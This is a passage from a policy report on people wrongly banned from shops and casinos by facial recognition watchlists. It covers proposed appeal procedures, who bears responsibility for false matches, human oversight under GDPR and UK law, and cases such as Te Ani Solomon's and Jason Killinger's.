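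| The day of the decision | Corrects or deletes a wrong entry at every business that received it, and tells the police if they have a copy |
| Two working days later | Sends the result in writing, with the reasons, the type of error and a list of who has received the correction |
| Two weeks later | Offers compensation if it was at fault |
| If the customer disagrees | Tells them how to take the case to an outside reviewer, free of charge |

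Under Foodstuffs North Island's August 2026 rules, a store must record why it agreed to or refused a request for removal, and head office audits how stores follow the process. The published rules set no deadline for a decision and do not suspend the ban in the meantime. They leave the decision to the store's authorised staff, who have discretion to remove someone "in limited circumstances" and may be the same people who added them.

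Under the rules, an appeal should give the date and time of the incident, what happened, and why the store should remove the entry. An offender can probably supply all of this, but the woman at Budgens could not have, because she was not present at the incident. She would have had to make an access request for the details first and then write again to appeal. If the store had given her a slip with a reference number, she could have appealed at once.

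The reviewer should require the business to prove its accusation. Clayton told the Guardian that he felt "guilty until proven innocent", and a customer who paid cash months ago may have no way to prove their innocence. If the business cannot produce evidence that the person did what the entry alleges, it should delete the entry. This rule will clear some thieves, but it also gives shops a reason to save the footage when they make an entry, which costs them very little.

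If Home Bargains had followed this procedure in Chester, Clayton would have left with a slip accusing him of hiding goods in a bag on a particular date. He could have phoned that afternoon, and a reviewer at head office would have had three working days to find and watch the footage. Facewatch eventually reached the right conclusion, so the evidence must have been available. The main benefit is that Clayton would not have had to learn about subject access requests to start a review.

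Most shops could spare the staff time to handle appeals. If one in ten of the roughly 870 people approached in the Foodstuffs trial had appealed, and each appeal had taken two hours, each of the 25 stores would have spent about seven hours on appeals in half a year. A chain that receives far more appeals than this is either approaching or listing too many people, which is useful for it to know.

Compensation should at least cover what the customer spent on clearing their name, plus something for the humiliation, and it should be available in cash. The business should not require the customer to stay silent in return. Outsiders know about most of these mistakes only because the people involved talked to journalists or campaigners, and a confidentiality clause would keep the next customer from learning that it had happened before. Accepting a small payment should not prevent the customer from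 seeking compensation in court.

Parking appeals in Britain are a precedent for outside review. Parking companies also use cameras to accuse people, by reading their number plates. A driver who disputes a charge from a member of the British Parking Association appeals first to the company and then, for free, to an independent service called POPLA, whose decision the company must accept. Retailers that share a watchlist could pay for a similar service and give it the power to delete entries. The ICO could then concentrate on companies that repeatedly break the law, and would not have to establish what happened in each disputed case.

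### Objections to the model

Shops often do not know the identity of the people they add to a watchlist, so staff cannot write to most of them at the time. Staff can tell them at the next visit, when the software recognises them and an employee is about to speak to them anyway. A wrongly banned customer still gets one unpleasant surprise, but then knows about the entry and can contest it before it affects them at other shops.

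Retailers have a more serious worry that an angry man might retaliate against whoever reported him. The slip does not need to name anyone, and the shop can blur other people's faces in any footage it releases, but in a small shop the accused man may still guess who the witness was. Long's footage put nobody at risk, but if the reviewer sees a real risk in another case, she could give the man only a summary and examine the full evidence herself. She should have to write down what the risk is, because a shop could otherwise use staff safety as an excuse to withhold a video of someone paying for his shopping.

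Some thieves will appeal just to get back in while their ban is suspended. They gain only a few days, in shops where staff know about the accusation and can watch them. A person who loses an appeal should not have the ban suspended again for the same entry unless they have new evidence. Suspension would be much easier to abuse if appeals took a month, which is another reason for short deadlines.

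An appeal also requires customers to identify themselves. Campaigners object to this with good reason, but the company needs some check on identity. Otherwise a man could send in a photograph of his former wife and find out whether any shop had accused her of theft, and perhaps where she shops.

The company still doesn't usually need a copy of a passport for this check. Many entries have no name, so the company can use the person's face, but not the name and number on their passport, to confirm that the entry is about them. British law allows a company to ask for extra information only when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, and only for what it needs. A customer with a slip could quote the reference number and let an employee compare their face with the picture, in the shop or on a video call. Anyone without a slip could send a new photograph of themselves holding up a code that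 the company has just given them. The company should delete the photograph once it has answered and never add it to the watchlist.

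## Who answers when staff follow the software

A customer can win an appeal and still not learn who was at fault. According to SmarterArticles, Sainsbury's said Warren Rajah's removal was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology in use". Companies have blamed human error for his case and several others. The supplier says its software was right, and the operator blames an employee, who was acting on an alert from a system the two companies had set up.

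A business can blame almost any wrongful removal on "human error" because nobody has to leave until an employee acts. Even if the software picked out the wrong face first, an employee also made a mistake by acting on the match. A store whose software sent 100 false alerts a week could blame human error each time staff failed to catch one. The customer would not learn from that explanation whether a better-run system would have prevented the mistake.

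### Who controls what

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The match threshold | The supplier or the operator's head office | False matches |
| How good a watchlist picture must be | The supplier or head office | False matches |
| Who goes on the list, and on what evidence | The store that reports the incident and whoever approves the entry | Wrong entries |
| What an alert shows and how long it stays live | The supplier and the operator | Wrong approaches |
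| Training, staffing and the time for a check | The operator | False matches that staff accept, and wrong approaches |
| Whether to accept a match, and whom to approach | The employee | False matches that staff accept, and wrong approaches |

For a false match, the company that set the threshold and accepted the picture should answer first. That is mainly the supplier in Facewatch's case, and head office in the New Zealand supermarkets. If staff approach the wrong person, the operator should answer because it decides staffing and training, but the supplier shares the blame if its alert left out the customer's clothes. The store that made a wrong entry is responsible for it, as is anyone who approved it without enough evidence, but the guard who later turns the customer away has done nothing wrong.

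Contracts and product design can shift these responsibilities. Woodhams reports that retailers using the Facewatch Live reporting platform decide what information to collect and whom to share it with. A retailer that uses the platform to send a false allegation to the police will find it hard to blame the supplier.

An employee deserves blame if she did not bother to check the match despite having clear pictures, enough time, proper training and the freedom to reject it. The customer can still hold the company responsible, because English law generally makes employers liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. This is more complicated when a guard comes from an outside security firm, because the shop can say that it does not employ him.

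In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In a shop, that is rarely the employee. If two more minutes of checking cost 50p per approach and caught half of the mistakes, preventing each wrong approach would cost about £97 at the New Zealand trial's rate of one in 97. That is slightly more than the £75 voucher Sainsbury's offered Rajah for its mistake. But an employee cannot take the extra two minutes if her manager expects her to act at once.

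### Te Ani Solomon

On 2 April 2024, Te Ani Solomon went shopping at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua, unaware that it was taking part in the Foodstuffs facial recognition trial. Two employees approached her, and one told her loudly that she had been "trespassed", or formally banned from the store. She showed them three forms of identification, but they kept questioning her identity. She left after about ten minutes, according to *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024). She had seen a picture on the employees' phone of what looked like a Māori woman in a cap.

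Solomon's documents proved her own name, but that would settle the matter only if staff knew the name of the woman in the watchlist picture, and many watchlist entries have no name. If the store had served that woman with a trespass notice, though, it may well have written her name on it, and someone could have checked the notice. In RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024), Solomon said the technology "was worth more than my word and my ID and photo".

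The store called it a "genuine case of human error" and said its staff would get more training. Solomon pointed out that they had been trained before the trial. The store's owners apologised to her, but she took a discrimination claim to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal. Her claim is mostly about the system, and she argues that Foodstuffs ran a live trial of technology with a known bias, at settings that made discrimination more likely.

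Foodstuffs replied that she was pursuing the wrong company, because the store's owners run it. Solomon thought the owners probably had little choice about joining the trial. If the tribunal accepts Foodstuffs' argument, the local owners might have to answer for software settings that head office controlled.

The Human Rights Review Tribunal's *Remedies awarded* lists no award to Solomon up to its latest entry, on 21 July 2026. It includes only successful claims, so hers may still be undecided, or may have settled or failed.

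### Jason Killinger

On 17 September 2023 the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, phoned the police to say that a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping there had come back. Its software had identified him, according to the *Complaint* by Keyser-Cooper, but the man was actually Jason Killinger, a truck driver whom Keyser-Cooper now represents. The software rated the two faces a 99.9% match, although the men differed considerably in height and weight and had different coloured eyes, according to CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software now suing officer*.

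Killinger gave the police officer, Richard Jager, a Nevada Real ID (a licence that meets stricter federal standards), a commercial driving licence and his Peppermill player's card. He also offered pay stubs, his vehicle registration and his union card. Jager arrested him anyway and suggested that Killinger had a contact at the state's motor vehicle department. The city's lawyer later defended the arrest by saying that Jager had previously encountered fake or fraudulently obtained Real IDs, and that people with a fake ID often have other documents too. By that reasoning, an innocent man cannot clear himself by producing more documents, because they only make him look better prepared.

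A city prosecutor could not confirm that Killinger was the barred man and passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched police footage of the man who had received the casino's trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

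The casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false. A former guard swore that closer to 50% were false on his shifts, that employees joked about it, and that they were constantly pressured to make arrests. He also said that nobody had discussed the Killinger case with him, which suggests he worked there afterwards, so his account may not describe the system as it was in 2023. If he is right, the guards knew the alerts were unreliable and acted on them because their managers wanted arrests, not because of automation bias.

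The casino settled with Killinger. In March 2026 the judge, Miranda Du, let him add the City of Reno to his lawsuit against Jager, based on how the city trained its officers. Jager had testified that the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager has since taken a course on facial recognition and says he would now decide differently. Killinger's lawyers have asked Du to find the city liable without a jury trial, and the ACLU and the Innocence Project support his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*).

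### Does the human check protect the customer or the company?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame in an automated system falls on the nearest worker, the human operator, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, so they responded in ways that made the accident worse. Much of the blame fell on them, although they were relying on a misleading panel that somebody else had designed. A shop employee who reads a match score as a "percentage of certainty" is in a similar position.

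The comparison is limited because a reactor's controls are hard to understand, whereas anyone can grasp that two photographs might show different people. The men who kept arguing with Solomon after she produced three documents had good reason to stop and could have. Elish explains why blaming them is not enough, but her argument does not excuse them.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. He argues that requiring oversight then makes things worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt flawed tools and lets them blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence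 that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

By that standard, a shop should test how well its staff compare faces before the system goes live. Foodstuffs and Sainsbury's publicly describe their training and checks, but neither has published such a test.

A person who has enough time, the right information and the authority to say no does prevent errors. Sheahan found the mistake in Reno by watching the footage, which neither Jager nor the casino's software had used. However, she did this only after the arrest, and her orders kept her from reporting what she found. Staff in the New Zealand trial left 534 alerts unconfirmed, and some of these were probably false matches that they caught. Green could accept this, because he objects to policies that assume good oversight without checking for it. A shop that relies on human review therefore has to show that its own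 employees can and do reject alerts.

### When a human step counts in law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as face templates.

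In guidance adopted in 2018, European regulators said that a company cannot escape Article 22 by adding a token human step, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A guard who ejects everyone the software flags without looking at the pictures plainly fails this test. If he looks but always agrees with the software, his employer would need evidence that he would reject a bad match. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a strict view in a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for fraud. It found Uber's human review little more than symbolic, partly because the company had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to do.

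The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay and sold the scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a rejected borrower could not get the score explained, because the bank would be unable to explain it and SCHUFA would not have to.

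The same gap exists between a shop and its supplier. If the guard ejects everyone flagged, the shop draws strongly on the alert, and the supplier that generated it might be the one making the automated decision. When the match is correct, retailers can fairly answer that people decided to ban the customer when they approved his watchlist entry, and that the software only helps enforce their decision. This answer does not work for a false match, because nobody decided to ban that visitor.

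British courts can take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, and Britain has replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A guard's involvement would very likely not count if he ejects everyone the software flags, but it probably would if he compares the faces himself and sometimes lets people stay.

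The Act lets companies make many significant decisions by software alone, as long as they explain them and let people contest them. But it keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data. A solely automated decision that uses face templates needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. A shop might argue that an owner's ordinary right to refuse entry is enough authorisation. If a court disagreed, ejecting everyone the software flagged would be unlawful even if the shop let them appeal.

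All of this applies only if being turned away is a significant enough decision, which the courts have not settled. The GDPR's examples of such decisions are an automatic refusal of credit and online recruitment without human involvement. Losing access to one nightclub seems less serious than either, but losing access to the only supermarket or pharmacy in town could easily be as serious, especially if other shops share the watchlist entry. A banned person could also argue that the ban has a legal effect, because it ends their permission to be on the premises and makes them a trespasser if they stay.

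### What a wrongly banned customer could sue for

| Claim in English law | What helps the customer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A spoken accusation of theft can be grounds for a claim without proof of financial loss | The customer must show serious harm to their reputation, and honest warnings between people with a shared interest may be protected |
| False imprisonment | Any complete restraint counts, however brief | Telling someone to leave does not restrain them |
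| Discrimination | Unequal error rates can amount to indirect discrimination without any intent | The companies hold the figures that would prove it |
| Data protection | Compensation covers distress as well as financial loss | Legal costs may exceed the award |

British courts appear to have issued no leading judgment on any of these claims in a case about a shop's facial recognition watchlist. The companies tend to apologise or settle. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to Uber Eats after failing its face checks, brought a discrimination claim, but the company settled in 2024 and no tribunal ruled on whether the software was biased.

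Defamation is a better claim for a customer like Byron Long than for Rajah, because an employee called Long a thief in front of others and his entry recorded a theft. But an accusation heard only by a few strangers in a queue who never learn the customer's name can do little harm to his reputation, so the claim is stronger if neighbours heard the accusation or the shop sent it to other businesses.

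Staff who hold a customer until the police arrive take a much bigger legal risk. In *R v Self* (1992), a store detective and a member of the public had tried to arrest a man for stealing a bar of chocolate. The jury acquitted him of the theft, and the Court of Appeal held that the pair had no power to arrest him, because private citizens can arrest someone for a past offence only if somebody has committed it. Nobody had stolen the toilet rolls in Danielle Horan's case, so if staff had detained her over them, they could not have relied on an honest belief that she had stolen them.

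Data protection law offers the best answer when a shop and its supplier blame each other. A company is a controller if it decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is used. If the shop and the supplier are both controllers and both responsible for the damage, the customer can claim full compensation from either one. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. A supplier that only follows the shop's instructions has narrower duties, so its liability depends largely on whether it also runs the watchlist.

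A contract between a retailer and its software supplier can decide which of them pays, but it cannot take away the customer's rights. Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the regulator pursued Rite Aid. A retailer should refuse such a clause, or at least insist on test results and access to the alert logs, because otherwise it carries the risk of errors that only the supplier can measure.

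Awards by New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal give some idea of what a successful claim might be worth. Since the start of 2024, the tribunal has awarded between NZ$2,000 and NZ$75,000 for humiliation, loss of dignity or hurt feelings. These cases involved very different conduct, including sexual harassment, and none was about a supermarket's cameras. But even the lowest award is many times the value of the vouchers that B&M and Sainsbury's offered.

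### Answering for a potential match

Fraser Sampson makes the suppliers' case in a recent essay, *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?* He argues that live facial recognition systems "don't accuse or arrest anyone". In his account, they register a potential match, a trained person checks it, and the shop or police force must answer for what it does next. He worries that people who blame the technology let its users off too easily. Sampson was the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, so he has an interest in where the blame falls.

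Sampson is right that an organisation should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming its software. The City of Reno comes close to doing that when it defends an officer for believing a casino's match over a stack of documents. But Sampson also says that when these systems produce a wrong result, the error is always human. O'Shea's account of the New Zealand trial contradicts this, since the software made the first mistake in all five of the cases then known. Facewatch, as a supplier, also approves entries, shares them between shops and has analysts who review matches, so it makes some of the decisions for which Sampson wants people to answer.

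Sampson compares facial recognition to a roadside breath test, which only gives an officer grounds to ask for an evidential sample. This is a good model, but most shops do not follow it. A driver's second test produces new evidence, but checking a shopper's match usually means looking again at the same two pictures. If shops followed this model, an alert would only entitle staff to look for other evidence, such as the customer's height on CCTV or the name on a trespass notice. Either could have cleared Killinger, who was visibly a different size from the barred man.

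### Records that show who was responsible

A casino that recorded the outcome of each alert could look up how many were false. The dispute in Reno over whether the figure was 10% or 50% should not depend on two men's conflicting memories. Police forces in Britain have a similar problem. According to Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate found that forces were not recording how they used retrospective facial recognition, so people could become suspects with no documented reason.

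| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Alerts that staff rejected, with the reason (different person, poor picture, customer gone) | Whether staff use their authority to say no, and which pictures or settings cause trouble |
| Time from alert to decision | Whether managers allow enough time for a check |
| The threshold and software version, and who last changed them | Which company to ask if false matches rise |
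| Who approved each entry, and what evidence they saw | Who should answer for a wrong entry |
| Complaints, dated from the first call or email | How long customers wait, including those who give up |
| Bans reversed, with the type of error and the company at fault | Whether the same store, supplier or approver keeps making mistakes |

The reasons staff give for rejecting alerts matter most when a company decides whom to hold responsible. If staff reject 40 alerts in a month because the watchlist picture is blurred, the fault lies with whoever accepts the pictures, and giving door staff more training will achieve little.

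The shop can keep these records without keeping pictures of innocent people's faces. Foodstuffs North Island's alert records already leave out the picture, and a short code for the outcome and the reason would add little personal information. The shop would keep pictures and footage only for cases in dispute.

Employees need some protection too. If managers use the log mainly to find someone to discipline, staff will stop recording their doubts, and the company will lose the evidence it needs to fix the system. Managers should first look for causes that affect everyone, such as a threshold that is too low or a shift with one person on duty, and discipline individuals only for carelessness or dishonesty.

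The totals should be public, broken down by store and supplier. The British government plans a code of practice for private companies that use facial recognition, alongside a Police Reform Bill, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. The code could specify which figures shops must publish. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, says making the code mandatory is vital. The shops with the most reversals would have the strongest reason not to sign up to a voluntary code.
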